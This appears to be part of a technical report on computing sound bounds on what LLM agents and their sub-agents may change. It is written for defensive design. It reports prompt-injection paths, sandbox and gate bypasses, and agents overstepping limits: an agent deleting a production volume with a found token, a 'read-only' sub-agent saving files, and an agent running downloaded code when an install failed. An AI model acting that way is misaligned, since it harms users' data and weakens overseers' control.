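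Written rules can take over some of the checking from a person. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks the recorded effects against a formal policy, but excludes outside state that its system can't trace. Such rules work best for harm that someone has anticipated. Cordon's limit on deletions would catch a script that emptied the notes folder, but not the installation script that fooled Claude, which changed only two files. A rule protecting `.env` would have caught that script, but only if someone had written the rule beforehand.

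## Whether an advance bound holds when the agent's behaviour varies

A list of staged changes describes one run, and an agent given the same request again may do something else. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. On deliberately vague requests, the score for arguments fell to 0.52.

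These models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and newer ones may behave more consistently. Yagubyan also found no link between varying arguments and failed tasks, since many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. But a different argument can also change which resource a call modifies. If the release assistant passes "2.4" to `publish_notes` in one run and "2.5" in the next, it overwrites a different file.

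An advance bound on what an agent may change can still hold when the agent's behaviour varies, because it only has to cover every choice the model could make, which doesn't require predicting the actual choice.

### Allowing for every choice

Suppose the model can call any of its tools with any arguments, in any order and any number of times. Let *T* be the set of tools, *A*(*t*) the arguments that tool *t* accepts, and *B*(*t*, *a*) a sound bound on what a call to *t* with arguments *a* may change. Then everything the agent can change through its tools lies in

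*E* = ⋃ *B*(*t*, *a*), taken over every *t* in *T* and every *a* in *A*(*t*)

Each call in a session uses some tool with some arguments, so *E* already contains whatever the call changes, no matter how many calls the session makes. The formula contains no probabilities, so an action the model would choose once in a million runs counts as much as one it always chooses. The bound also holds if an attacker controls the model.

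The safety proof for ELBA also covers every choice the model could make, and the synopses that Adam and colleagues computed from tool code don't depend on the model either.

Each *B*(*t*, *a*) has to hold in every state the session could reach, because one call may alter what a later call does. The union also includes calls that a sensible model would never make, such as publishing notes for a version called `../index`. The release team therefore needs the path check described earlier, which rejects any path outside the notes folder.

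With that check in place, and counting only `update_ticket` for the sub-agent, the release assistant's union looks like this:

| | Without `run_command` | With `run_command` |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `file:notes/*.md`, `file:logs/publish` | Also `file:build/*` and the whole public site |
| Messages | `message:subscribers`, `message:release-team` | `message:*` |
| Tickets | `ticket:*` | `ticket:*` |

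Without `run_command`, the bound is loose but informative. Someone could use it to decide that the assistant may work unattended, as long as the team keeps a copy of its tickets and can tolerate an unwanted announcement. Adding `run_command` extends the bound to everything the build account can reach, including anything accessible with the web host's and mail service's keys. Better declarations for the other tools can't reduce this, because the bound is a union and includes everything the shell may modify. To shrink it, the team has to remove the shell or run it with narrower permissions.

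Removing an agent's other tools but leaving it the shell may do little to limit its effects. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, had a commercial coding agent list the 143 tools available in one session and sort them by ten broad kinds of effect. For each kind, Takashita asked whether the agent could still produce the effect if it kept the shell but lost the other tools meant for it. The agent could still write files, start processes, use the network, change the code repository and read secrets from the environment. The other five kinds, which included publishing and messaging people, needed credentials that the shell lacked. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, so the inventory is rough, and it covers only one product.

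The union does not limit how many times an agent repeats an action. A release assistant stuck in a loop could invent five hundred version numbers and announce each of them to subscribers while staying within its bound. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a separate analysis to find loops that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit.

### Four conditions

The argument works only if the set of tools stays fixed, every action goes through those tools, no tool runs code the agent newly wrote, and the agent can't use credentials the bound doesn't cover.

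Many agents no longer have a fixed set of tools. In Takashita's session, 43 of the 143 tools were visible at the start, and the agent could load the other 100 by searching for them. A union over the visible tools would have covered all ten kinds of effect, but it could still have missed particular resources. For example, 12 visible tools and 28 hidden ones could change an external service, and some of the hidden ones may have reached services that none of the visible ones could. A harness that knows the whole catalogue can take the union over all of it. If servers can add or replace tools during a session, the harness has to recompute the bound before the agent uses the new ones.

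It is also easy to overlook an action that bypasses the restricted tools. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for experiments with coding agents, put the agent's shell in a sandbox that denied access to certain files, but the harness carried out file reads itself, outside the sandbox. A marker planted in a forbidden file turned up in the agent's final message. After 132 rules were added for the harness's own tools, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file. A file-writing tool inside the harness would escape the sandbox in the same way.

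Shell access alone can let an agent disable the checks on its later actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes a gate that checks each of an agent's actions, and acknowledges that an agent with a local shell could edit the configuration file that installs the gate.

An advance bound can fail when one tool writes a file and another runs it. In an example from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a script, saves it and runs it. Suppose a team had bounded the tool that runs scripts by analysing every script already in its folder. The bound would not cover the downloaded script, which could do anything the tool's account allows. To keep the bound sound, the team could stop the agent from writing to that folder, or treat the tool as a shell.

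The union of the tools' bounds still holds when an agent combines tools, as long as each tool's bound allows for how the other tools can affect that tool. People who examine tools one at a time often miss these interactions. Wu and colleagues tested 20 agent applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool.

The PocketOS incident involved a newly found credential. The agent could send requests to Railway all along, but it could delete the volume only after it found a token. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treated the request like one from an ordinary deployment script. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the incident took nine seconds, so nobody could have recalculated the bound in time.

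A credential enlarges the bound only if some tool can use it. Suppose a colleague pastes a server key into ticket 42, and the release assistant reads the ticket. If the assistant has `run_command`, it could use the key to log in to the server. None of its other tools accepts a key, so without `run_command` it couldn't change anything new, although it might leak the key by copying it into the public notes. A team that keeps `run_command` therefore has to account for secrets that might turn up during a session as well as those already on the machine.

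### Tightening the bound as facts arrive

The union over all tools and arguments is the bound to use when nothing else is known. As the agent works, the harness learns facts that rule out some possibilities, and it can take the union over those that remain. Suppose a user asks the release assistant, without `run_command`, to update the notes for 2.4, which are already on the site:

| What the harness knows | What may still change |
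|---|---|
| The list of tools | `file:notes/*.md`, `file:logs/publish`, `message:subscribers`, `message:release-team`, `ticket:*` |
| An enforced plan to read tickets and publish one set of notes | `file:notes/*.md`, `file:logs/publish`, `message:subscribers`, `message:release-team` |
| The call, `publish_notes("2.4")` | `file:notes/2.4.md`, `file:logs/publish`, `message:subscribers`, `message:release-team` |
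| That notes for 2.4 exist and nobody can delete them during the call | `file:notes/2.4.md`, `file:logs/publish` |

Each row covers only some of the possibilities in the row above, so the bound shrinks but stays sound. The last row omits both messages because the tool contacts the mail service only about new notes.

*Agents as Software* (2026) lists what a developer can check before an agent runs, including its prompts, tool definitions, policies and intended workflow. Not all of these narrow the bound. A policy that makes the harness refuse calls that touch tickets removes `ticket:*` from the bound, but a prompt instruction never to touch tickets doesn't, because the model might ignore it.

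A plan likewise does not change the bound if the model can abandon it, so some systems enforce the plan. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes two of them. CaMeL uses the user's request to work out the expected steps and data flow, and holds the agent to them. DRIFT draws up a sequence of function calls and a checklist of their parameters before the agent starts.

An early plan can prove wrong for the task. In Sequeira and Iqbal's comparison on two benchmarks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs. They were promoting a rival system, but they also cite a separate finding that CaMeL completed none of one benchmark's open-ended tasks.

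Even a correct plan can leave the bound wide. A typical request in these benchmarks is to read a file called `payments.txt` and pay the bill in it. The plan can limit the agent to one payment, but nobody knows the recipient until the agent reads the file, so a bound set before then has to include every account the tool can pay.

Once the harness has a call's arguments, it can compute a much narrower bound, except for `run_command`, where the arguments barely help. This bound covers only that call, which is enough to decide whether to ask the user about it. But someone deciding whether to leave the agent running overnight needs a bound on the whole session, which has to come from the list of tools or an enforced plan.

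### What agents do with written instructions

A reviewer might derive a tighter bound from a skill document by assuming that an agent told to run three commands will do roughly what those commands do. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* tested this assumption with one agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, and 39 skills from a public registry. The agent followed each document in a disposable container. The same program then classified the commands the agent ran and the code blocks in the document, using classes such as running remote code or reading credentials.

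| Commands the agent ran | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copied exactly from the document | 2 | 1.4% |
| Different, but of a class found in the document's code blocks | 92 | 63.9% |
| Of a class found in none of its code blocks | 50 | 34.7% |

Agents add checks, change options and split steps. For example, one document contained a one-line command that downloads and runs an installer. When that command failed, the agent saved the installer to a file and read it.

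A list of approved command texts would therefore have blocked nearly everything the agent did. The 34.7% is harder to interpret because all 50 of those commands fell into the general shell class, which the program assigns to any command that fits no other class. The researchers had chosen only documents with at least one command from a more specific class, so if a document contained only a risky installer, an ordinary command to view a file would have counted as unexpected. The agent never ran a command from a more severe class than its document contained.

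The general class still isn't evidence of harmlessness, because two commands in it can write to completely different files. The experiment didn't compare the resources the agent changed with those the document's commands would have changed.

The researchers work for Pheo, which sells a product for checking agents' actions at run time, and the result favours that approach. They used one model on one day. An earlier run gave a similar share, 36.6% of 93 commands, but they hadn't kept the program that produced it.

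The experiment shows that a document doesn't limit what an agent following it will do, but it isn't evidence against bounds based on the tools. Every command went through a shell in a container that had no credentials and no access to the host's files. Those restrictions applied equally to the two copied commands and the 142 others, so a bound based on the container's permissions didn't depend on how the agent interpreted its instructions.

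*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) similarly limits its soundness guarantee to the commands, web addresses and other operations that its analyser extracts from a skill. The guarantee does not cover how a model interprets the skill's instructions.

### Bounds learned from past runs

Another approach is to learn from an agent's past runs what its legitimate behaviour looks like, and block anything that doesn't fit. Sequeira and Iqbal's system, Agent-Sentry, records where the arguments of each call came from, for example the user's request or an e-mail from a stranger. It checks new calls in up to three steps:

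- A classifier compares the call with patterns from past runs. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
- For unclear calls, an allowlist accepts sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, if they are familiar and come from trusted sources.
- A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with what the user asked for.

Agent-Sentry can distinguish calls that a permission system would treat identically. In some benchmark tasks, the user wants to e-mail a colleague named Lily. In another, the user wants to delete a calendar event, but an attacker's text tells the agent to e-mail Lily. Any sound bound on the e-mail tool includes Lily's mailbox in both cases. Agent-Sentry can block the attacker's message because the address came from outside content and the user hadn't asked for an e-mail.

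Sequeira and Iqbal collected 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents and tested the system on runs they had held back from fitting. It allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. They then tested it on the benchmarks' original tasks, which they hadn't used for fitting. It blocked 90.9% of attacks there but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. A version with simpler rules in place of the trained classifier allowed 89.3% of legitimate runs in the first test and 79.1% in the second.

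The seven agents had the same tools in both tests, so a union over their tools would not have changed, but the tasks did. The original prompts left more of the arguments to outside content, which made legitimate calls resemble attacks, and some tasks needed sequences of tools that the system had never seen. Only 126 of the original runs were legitimate, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

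A learned bound can also let attacks through. Agent-Sentry missed 3.2% of attacks in the first test and 9.1% in the second. In the version with simpler rules, the first step allows any call that triggers none of them, so an unfamiliar call may run without further checks. Sequeira and Iqbal accept that coverage of legitimate behaviour is "never static" and suggest updating the system regularly with new runs. Agent-Sentry is better suited to catching suspicious calls within an outer bound set by permissions, which limit the damage when it misses one.

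### What a clean record can establish

A simpler way to learn from past runs is to count how many passed without a particular change. Suppose the release team has watched `publish_notes` run ten times, and it has never sent a message to the release team. Let *p* be the chance that a run sends one. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a message is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

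(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without the change | 95% upper limit on its rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |

Ten clean runs are thus compatible with a tool that sends the message about a quarter of the time. The 25.9% figure is the highest rate that ten clean runs fail to rule out at this level of confidence, not the chance that the eleventh run sends the message. For a larger number of runs *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, so reducing it to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many runs, and no number of runs reduces it to zero.

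*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* uses this formula to criticise the rule that an agent may act without supervision after ten approved actions, and admits that ten is the default in Pheo's own product. A stricter threshold takes many more approvals to reach if one rejection resets the count to zero, as it does in that product. An agent that makes a mistake 5% of the time would need an average of 392 approvals to reach 59 clean runs in a row.

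The risk of an unwanted change also grows with the number of actions. If each action has a 0.5% chance of causing one, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions has a 99.3% chance of causing at least one.

Real runs are rarely independent. `publish_notes` messages the release team only after the mail service has refused the announcement too many times. If the service works all week, 59 runs that week amount to little more than one observation that the service was working. Approved runs are also biased because a person has already stopped the bad ones, so the team can't infer from the record how the agent would behave without a reviewer.

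The limit also applies only to the conditions that produced the record. A new model, prompt or environment can have a different *p*, and the old runs are not a sample from the new conditions. For example, in Yagubyan's results, GPT-4.1 used an average of 1.6 different tool sequences over ten runs of a task, while Llama 3.3 averaged 3.3.

Prompts can matter even more. Wu and colleagues wrote prompts meant to lead agents through particular chains of tools, and at first the agents followed only 27% of the chains. After the researchers revised the prompts to fix the failures, the agents followed 95%. Testing only the first prompts would have missed most of the chains the agents could follow. An attacker can revise prompts too, so a rate measured on ordinary requests does not show how agents will behave under attack.

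The environment had a large effect in two of Pheo's tests. The researchers gave an agent skills whose documents included an action that their product never permits without supervision, such as running code straight from the internet. The agent attempted such an action with 4 of 54 skills in an early test and 23 of 53 in a later one. They think the main reason for the increase is that the agent's commands really ran in the later test, so it got as far as the installation steps. They had also changed how they selected the skills, so the environment may not explain the whole difference. In one case, though, the agent tried to install a program with the package manager Homebrew, and when that failed in the container, it fetched code from the network and ran it.

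After any such change, the team has to restart its count of clean runs. It has to recompute the union over the tools only if the change affects the tools, what they can reach, or the credentials the agent can find.

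## Counting the changes made by sub-agents

The bound on the release assistant includes `ticket:*` because of the sub-agent that `delegate` starts. That is enough only if the sub-agent can't start agents of its own. If it can, the bound must also cover whatever those agents, and any agents they start in turn, may change.

### The set for a delegating call

For an agent *g*, let OWN(*g*) be the union of the bounds on its tools, leaving out any tool that starts another agent. Let STARTS(*g*) be the agents that *g* may start. Everything that may change once *g* is running lies in

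*S*(*g*) = OWN(*g*) ∪ ⋃ *S*(*h*), taken over every *h* in STARTS(*g*)

A call that starts *g* has *S*(*g*) as its bound. (In ETAS, the compiler forms a similar union from the agents' types.)

`delegate(task)` starts a sub-agent that we'll call the ticket agent. This agent has one tool that writes, and it starts no other agents, so the bound for the call is `ticket:*`. Suppose the team adds a messenger agent, which messages the people following a ticket. The ticket agent may start the messenger after an edit, and the messenger may start the ticket agent again if it notices a mistake.

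| Agent | Changes through its own tools | May start | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | `ticket:*` | Messenger | `ticket:*`, `message:followers` |
| Messenger | `message:followers` | Ticket agent | `ticket:*`, `message:followers` |

Each set depends on the other, but the fixed-point iteration used for MOD sets handles this cycle too. It stops once each agent's set includes the other's pattern. Running more copies of an agent does not change the set. For example, OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, suggests a prompt that starts a separate agent for each of six points in a code review, and if all six have the same tools, their combined set is the same as that of one reviewer.

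Knowing which agents belong in STARTS is harder. Anthropic gives Claude Code's general-purpose sub-agent every tool available to sub-agents, but denies its Plan sub-agent the tools for writing and editing files. A harness that checks which type a call names can use the narrower bound for calls to Plan. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, a sub-agent can run under another agent's identity if the configuration allows it. Until the model chooses an identity, the bound has to cover all the permitted ones.

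### What sub-agents inherit

A sub-agent often gets its parent's powers. In Nous Research's Hermes agent, sub-agents inherit the parent's enabled sets of tools, according to the developer's *delegation patterns*. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how much authority agents hold in three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. An agent scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, a half if it needs one other participant, and so on. These scores are then averaged.

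In Codex's approval mode, the main agent and its sub-agents all scored 0.764. OpenCode's sub-agents also scored the same as their main agent. In Gemini CLI's default mode, a generalist sub-agent matched the main agent's 0.527, but an investigator scored 0.115 and a help agent scored zero.

Inheritance doesn't widen the bound on a whole session, because the sub-agent can't change anything its parent couldn't. But it makes the bound on a single delegating call as wide as the session's, so someone who approves "summarise these tickets" may be approving any change the parent could make.

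*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that only needs to write a summary should not inherit permission to write elsewhere. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes this a rule by checking, before a sub-agent starts, that its permitted operations and destinations are subsets of its parent's. For example, a coordinating agent that may send output to the user and to internal systems can create a formatting agent that may send it only to the user. If the coordinator also tries to let the formatter send output to an external web address, the system refuses the delegation.

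Limits written into the task are weaker than limits enforced by permissions. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, describes how a sub-agent can receive a task without the restrictions the user placed on it. For example, a coordinator might shorten "tidy the 2.4 tickets, but leave 42 alone" to "tidy the 2.4 tickets", unintentionally dropping the restriction. If the sub-agent's permissions exclude ticket 42, it can't modify that ticket even when the instruction omits the restriction.

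The release assistant breaks the subset rule because its sub-agent can edit tickets and the assistant can't. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture in which an independent authority would grant the extra permission. That would make clear who allowed the edits, but `ticket:*` still belongs in the set for `delegate`.

### A read-only review that saved a file

Tan and colleagues cite a user's bug report about a Codex sub-agent assigned a read-only review of a code change. The sub-agent called an image generator and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. The repository's files didn't change, so anyone who checked only those would have concluded that the review had changed nothing.

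A Codex contributor classified the incident as model behaviour, although the report's title suggests prompt injection or a corrupted tool call. A user made a similar complaint in *Generating unnecessary images*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, another coding agent. One reply says that GPT-5.2 sometimes uses the image tool unprompted and calls this a known quirk. This makes the contributor's explanation plausible, though it doesn't establish what happened in Codex. Whichever explanation is right, "read-only" described the sub-agent's task rather than its tools. A bound computed from those tools would have included the saved image.

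Tan and colleagues also cite a report, acknowledged by a maintainer, that a child agent in the open-source agent Goose did not inherit its parent's approval setting. An approval setting determines whether anyone can refuse a change, but it doesn't shrink the may-modify set, because a person could approve any change in that set.

### Loops and the number of changes

The set, like the bound on a single agent, doesn't limit repetition, so the ticket agent and the messenger could keep correcting tickets and announcing the corrections indefinitely. A team that cares about this also needs a bound on the number of changes.

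Limiting the depth of delegation helps only partly. Under *DelegateGuard*'s rule, each child has a lower depth allowance than its parent, and an agent with an allowance of zero can't delegate, so every chain ends. But one parent may still start many children. If each agent can start at most *b* others and the first has an allowance of *d*, the total number of agents is at most

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

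If each agent can start five sub-agents, and sub-agents can be nested three levels deep, there can be 156 agents, including the first. If each can make 20 changes, the total can reach 3,120. That total is unbounded unless the number of sub-agents each agent can start is also limited.

A shared budget gives a tighter bound. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the budgets of sub-agents running at the same time cannot total more than their parent has left. If the budget counts changes and the system deducts whatever sub-agents spend, an assistant with a budget of 100 can't cause more than 100 changes, however many agents share the work. The system must deduct each allocation in one uninterrupted step, or two sub-agents starting together could both receive the last of the budget.

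*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents an analyser that searches source code for missing limits of this kind. It builds a graph of model calls, tool calls and transfers between agents, then reports any cycle that the program can keep repeating without an effective limit. An exit that depends on the model deciding to stop doesn't count as an effective limit. A limit on a different loop doesn't count either. For example, capping each sub-agent at ten turns doesn't stop the parent from starting new sub-agents forever.

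The researchers ran the analyser on 6,549 repositories and confirmed 68 of its 74 reports, in 47 projects. Fourteen of the confirmed cases were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The six false alarms were real loops, but they had limits that the analyser failed to recognise, such as a framework's default.

The 47 projects are a minimum. The researchers looked for missed cases by checking extra warnings from two language-model baselines, and found seven. They ran those baselines only on the 264 projects where their own analyser had already found a suspicious loop, so the check couldn't find missed cases in the other 6,285.

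The study is also better evidence of wasted computation than of repeated changes to external state. The analyser looks for "state-growing" operations, but this mostly means a growing message history. The researchers listed exhausted API budgets as an impact in 65 of the 68 cases. They mention repeated external side effects as a danger but don't count them.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, agents that retried after an ambiguous failure without checking the external state often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking first reduced the duplicates in every setting tested. Unchecked retries are worse with delegation because one call can make many changes. If `delegate` times out after the messenger has written to half the followers, calling it again may send those people a second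 message.

A check of the final state can miss duplicate side effects, since the tickets will look the same either way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which studies these duplicates, therefore also keeps an *effect ledger*, a record of each effect as it happens. The harness could use such a ledger to give a new messenger agent a list of followers to skip.

### Finding the links between agents in code

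To compute *S*(*g*) from source code, an analyser has to find out which agents can start which others. Ordinary program analysis looks for function calls, but agent frameworks often create these links in other ways. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, give the example of a research agent that can pass work to an operations agent:

| Code | Link it creates |
|---|---|
| `@function_tool` above a function | The framework registers the function as a tool. |
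| `tools=[send_email]` | The operations agent may send email. |
| `handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops_agent)]` | The research agent may transfer control to the operations agent. |
| `session=session` | The two agents share a stored history. |

The framework, not any line of this program, calls the operations agent if the research agent's model outputs a transfer request. The first entry in the table is a *decorator*, a label that makes Python pass a function to other code, here the framework's tool registry.

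Wang and colleagues' analyser, AgentFlow, recognises 143 such constructs from five frameworks. It traces each name to its definition, so it can link `ops_agent` in the handoff to the agent that holds `send_email`. It then builds a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. In this graph, the control links from the research agent lead to a web search, the operations agent and the email tool. Starting the research agent may therefore cause an email to be sent, even though the only tool it holds itself is a search.

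The researchers use the graph to list a program's components and to find where prompts can influence dangerous tools. It could also supply the STARTS lists for a may-modify set. The graph doesn't describe what happens inside a tool, so each tool would still need a footprint or an analysis of its code.

On a sample of 60 programs, AgentFlow identified 738 agents, while two existing tools identified 284 and 149. A manual audit gives some evidence that AgentFlow's graph is correct, which the larger count alone doesn't prove. In 5,399 programs, AgentFlow reported 4,357 paths from prompts to sensitive tools. The auditors checked 100 of these reports and judged 73 correct. In another 25, the path existed but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, for example because it only read files. So 98 of the 100 reported paths existed.

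Missed paths matter more for a bound. The auditors also checked 100 agents that had privileged tools but no reported risk, and AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine of them. The causes included tools that the program attached only at runtime and developers' own wrappers around commands. The audit tested for risky paths and didn't measure how many links between agents were missing from the graphs. AgentFlow also doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code.

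In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) works in the opposite direction with an analyser called AgentSecGraph. It starts from operations such as writing a file or calling an external tool, and traces backwards to see whether an agent's input can influence them. It found 23,866 candidate operations in 67 repositories.

| Evidence the analyser found | Share of relevant candidates |
|---|---|
| A framework construct connected to the operation | 3.14% |
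| An input that may influence the operation | 41.15% |
| The same, for file writes only | 84.14% |
| The same, for calls to external tools only | 11.28% |

Many candidates may have nothing to do with an agent's input, so the low shares don't show that the analyser failed. But its tracing is mostly local, so it is poorly suited to following a request through several agents. Cui acknowledges that it can miss functions chosen by name, tools registered while the program runs, and permissions that exist only in the running system.

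Cui produced a graph for every candidate, but this shows only that the program finished running. As a stronger check, Cui reproduced 22 behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and protections or other constraints kept the other 20 from qualifying as vulnerabilities. Cui also listed 344 operations for measuring how many the analyser misses, but independent reviewers haven't labelled them all, so the number missed isn't known yet. Without that number, a missing link in the graph isn't reliable proof that an agent lacks access.

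Some links aren't in the parent's code. Goose's documentation explains how to attach Codex as a sub-agent through an MCP server. Codex follows its own configuration file, which in the example lets it write to the workspace without asking for approval. An analyser that reads only Goose's code wouldn't find that permission.

Unlike both analysers, the harness can read its live registry at the moment of a call to see which agents and tools it would allow, including those that a program registered a second earlier. If an entry leads to an outside agent whose tools the harness can't list, it has to use that agent's permissions as the bound on what the agent may change, or assume it may change any external state.

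### Changes that come later

A call that starts a sub-agent can return before the sub-agent makes any changes. OpenClaw's tool for starting sub-agents returns an identifier immediately and reports the result later, whereas Codex waits for all the results the user requested. If a harness lists changes as soon as OpenClaw's call returns, the list may be empty even though the sub-agent later rewrites a ticket. Such later changes still belong in the set of changes counted for that call.

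The agent that made the call may even no longer be running by then. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can continue unseen after someone terminates their supervisor, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also requires that a child's permission expire no later than its parent's. An auditor can then tell when the sub-agent should lose the ability to make further changes, although an early cancellation may take a while to reach a disconnected agent.

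It is less clear what to do when one agent writes something that another agent reads later. AgentFlow draws this as a path from the first agent to a shared memory and on to the second agent. The release team has such a path already. The ticket agent edits ticket 42, and the release assistant later reads it while preparing the public notes. There are two defensible bounds for `update_ticket(42, text)`:

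- The narrow bound is `ticket:42`.
- The wide bound also includes everything that agents reading the ticket may change, everything that readers of those changes may change, and so on.

The wide bound is justified because text from the ticket can end up on the public site, and instructions hidden in that text might cause the assistant to do something else. An agent that isn't allowed to publish could use the ticket to get another agent to publish for it. Settings files carry a similar risk. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes attacks that used a permitted file write to add more dangerous tools to a coding agent's approved list.

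The wide bound soon includes nearly everything. If the release assistant has `run_command`, correcting a typo in a ticket "may change" anything the build account can reach. A harness that acted on this bound would ask for approval at every edit. It would also check too early, because the assistant's later calls will have their own bounds, based on actual arguments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends authorising each privileged action when it happens, including after delays and handoffs.

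The choice should depend on whether an independent check stands between the write and the later change.

| What the agent writes | What happens before the later change | What to include in the set |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | The job runs automatically. | The schedule and everything the job may change |
| A setting that adds tools or removes approvals | Later checks use the altered setting. | The setting and everything it newly allows |
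| A ticket or memory entry | The harness checks the next agent's calls as usual. | Only the ticket or entry |

The last row is safe only if the next agent's bound holds for any text that agent might read. The union of everything its tools can modify meets this condition. But if the team trusts the tickets and so lets the release assistant publish without approval, a ticket edit can lead directly to a public change. The approval for the edit then has to cover the publication too.

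## What can be known about changes inside remote services

When the ticket agent calls `update_ticket(42, text)`, the harness sends a request to the company that hosts the issue tracker and gets back a short reply. The footprint `ticket:42` covers the change the agent requested. Anything else the tracker changes as a result depends on code and settings the harness can't read.

Trofimov and Novikov describe this as a difference of level. `book_flight` is a single operation for an agent, but for its provider it is a workflow of further operations, and the caller can't tell how many there are or how deeply they are nested. This structure often becomes apparent only when something breaks. If a step inside the provider's workflow times out, the caller can't confirm the outcome.

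### How one write spreads

ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment, lets each customer write business rules that run automatically when a record changes. For *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow with more than 4,000 such rules and 55 longer workflows. In one sample log, updating an incident led to 88 recorded changes in four tables. Their logs exclude internal system tables, where some actions cause hundreds of changes.

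One rule can also trigger another. In the paper's main example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to a user. If the user now has more than three items, one rule lowers the user's security clearance. This triggers a second rule, which takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance. The agent sees only that the assignment succeeded. A footprint written from the tool's arguments would list only the assigned item, but the call may also change the user's clearance and any other equipment the user holds.

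When four models saw only the tools' replies, they completed between 22% and 38% of the tasks in this environment, but only 2% to 8% without violating a constraint. When they also saw a log of every change, they completed between 14% and 30% without a violation. Newer models have replaced all four and may reason better about such constraints, but they still can't learn about a side effect from a reply that omits it.

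The rules also differ from one customer to the next, so the same call with the same arguments can have different effects at two companies. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the changes an action would cause. They scored each answer by dividing the number of changes that were both predicted and real by the number that were predicted, real or both. Four leading models scored about 38% to 42% when they could read the rules and 10% to 11% when they couldn't. The scores were low partly because the researchers had invented the tables so that models couldn't rely on memory. In the definition of *M*(*t*, *a*, *s*), the rules are part of the state *s*. A caller that can't read them has to allow for every rule the customer might have installed, and those rules could affect most of the platform.

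A caller's permissions don't necessarily limit what its call can change. A rule inside the service may run with the service's own authority instead of the caller's, so a token that only allows editing tickets might trigger a rule that closes a customer's account. A bound based on credentials is sound only if it includes, for each credential, the changes made by any rules that its use can trigger.

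Triggers can start other software too. If the release team keeps its notes in a code repository, saving a file there may start a build pipeline that republishes the whole site. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain agent that starts automatically when stock falls below a threshold and writes a purchase order. A tool that corrects a stock count could therefore cause an order. Like a scheduled job, the order belongs in the set of state the correction may modify, unless there is an independent check between the two.

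A request may change something even if the caller gets an error. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, can pass each request to *webhooks*, which are outside programs that check or modify it. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, some webhooks also make changes elsewhere while processing a request, and the request can still fail afterwards.

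An agent could try to learn the hidden rules by experiment. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits records on a ServiceNow test system, observes what else changes, and writes down the rules it infers. The system started with 25 rules, and the agent's notation could express 20 of them. Three models recovered between 14 and 17 of those 20, although they could also read the rule definitions while experimenting. Most of the rules they missed were ones they had never tried to trigger. A bound built from their lists would be unsound because the lists are incomplete.

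The researchers then changed one rule, added another and removed a third, all without notice. Every model picked up the changed rule and the new one, but none dropped the removed one. Keeping a removed rule is the less harmful mistake for a may-modify set, because it only makes the set too large.

### One resource under several names

A bound on what a call may change is useful only if the harness can match the names in it with other names for the same target. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' actions, gives the example of one request to deploy `billing` to `prod` and another to deploy `svc_billing` to `production`, where both refer to the same target. *Faramesh* recognises this using a fixed table of aliases, so someone must have entered them beforehand.

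On a local disk, a harness can follow links to check whether two paths lead to the same file. With a remote service, it depends on the provider to tell it whether two names refer to the same thing. Suppose the issue tracker accepts both a ticket's number and an internal code, so that `ticket:42` and `ticket:9f3c` are the same ticket. A harness that compares only names might run updates to both in parallel, and a rule that protects `ticket:42` wouldn't stop a call that used the code. Even if the footprint of each call were correct, the harness would miss that both names refer to the ticket being changed.

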